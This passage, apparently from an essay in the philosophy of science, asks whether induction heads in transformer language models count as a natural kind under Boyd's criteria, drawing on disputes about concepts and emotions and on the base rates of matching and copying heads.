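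Taylor illustrates this with a dispute about concepts. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf treats the fact that people store all concepts in long-term memory as evidence that concepts are a kind. Edouard Machery replies that different types of concept probably follow different rules for storage and retrieval. Both use Boyd's criteria, but Machery demands similarity at a finer level of detail. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind.

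Induction heads raise all three problems. The cluster has five main properties, and Boyd's account doesn't determine whether five is enough. The description "uses information about the preceding token" fits more networks than "depends on a previous-token head" does. Researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether smeared keys and previous-token heads belong to the same mechanism.

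None of this affects what researchers should expect from an untrained model. Two researchers could make the same forecasts for the Swahili model even if only one of them calls its induction heads a kind. Taylor recommends examining closely how a science predicts and explains things, and on that approach the forecasts matter more than the label.

A more radical view is that we should abandon the category. Machery wants psychologists to stop using the term "concept", and Griffiths has argued the same about "emotion". Someone who took this view of induction heads would replace the term with narrower ones for each circuit, or just report whether a head matches and whether it copies. She could still use the list of conditions to predict what a new model will do, but she would predict each property separately.

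The usual reply, that the category is justified because matching indicates copying, holds only if matching heads copy more often than other heads do. But copying is also common among heads that don't match. If 80% of matching heads in some large model copied and 80% of the other heads did too, finding that a head matches would give no extra reason to expect it to copy.
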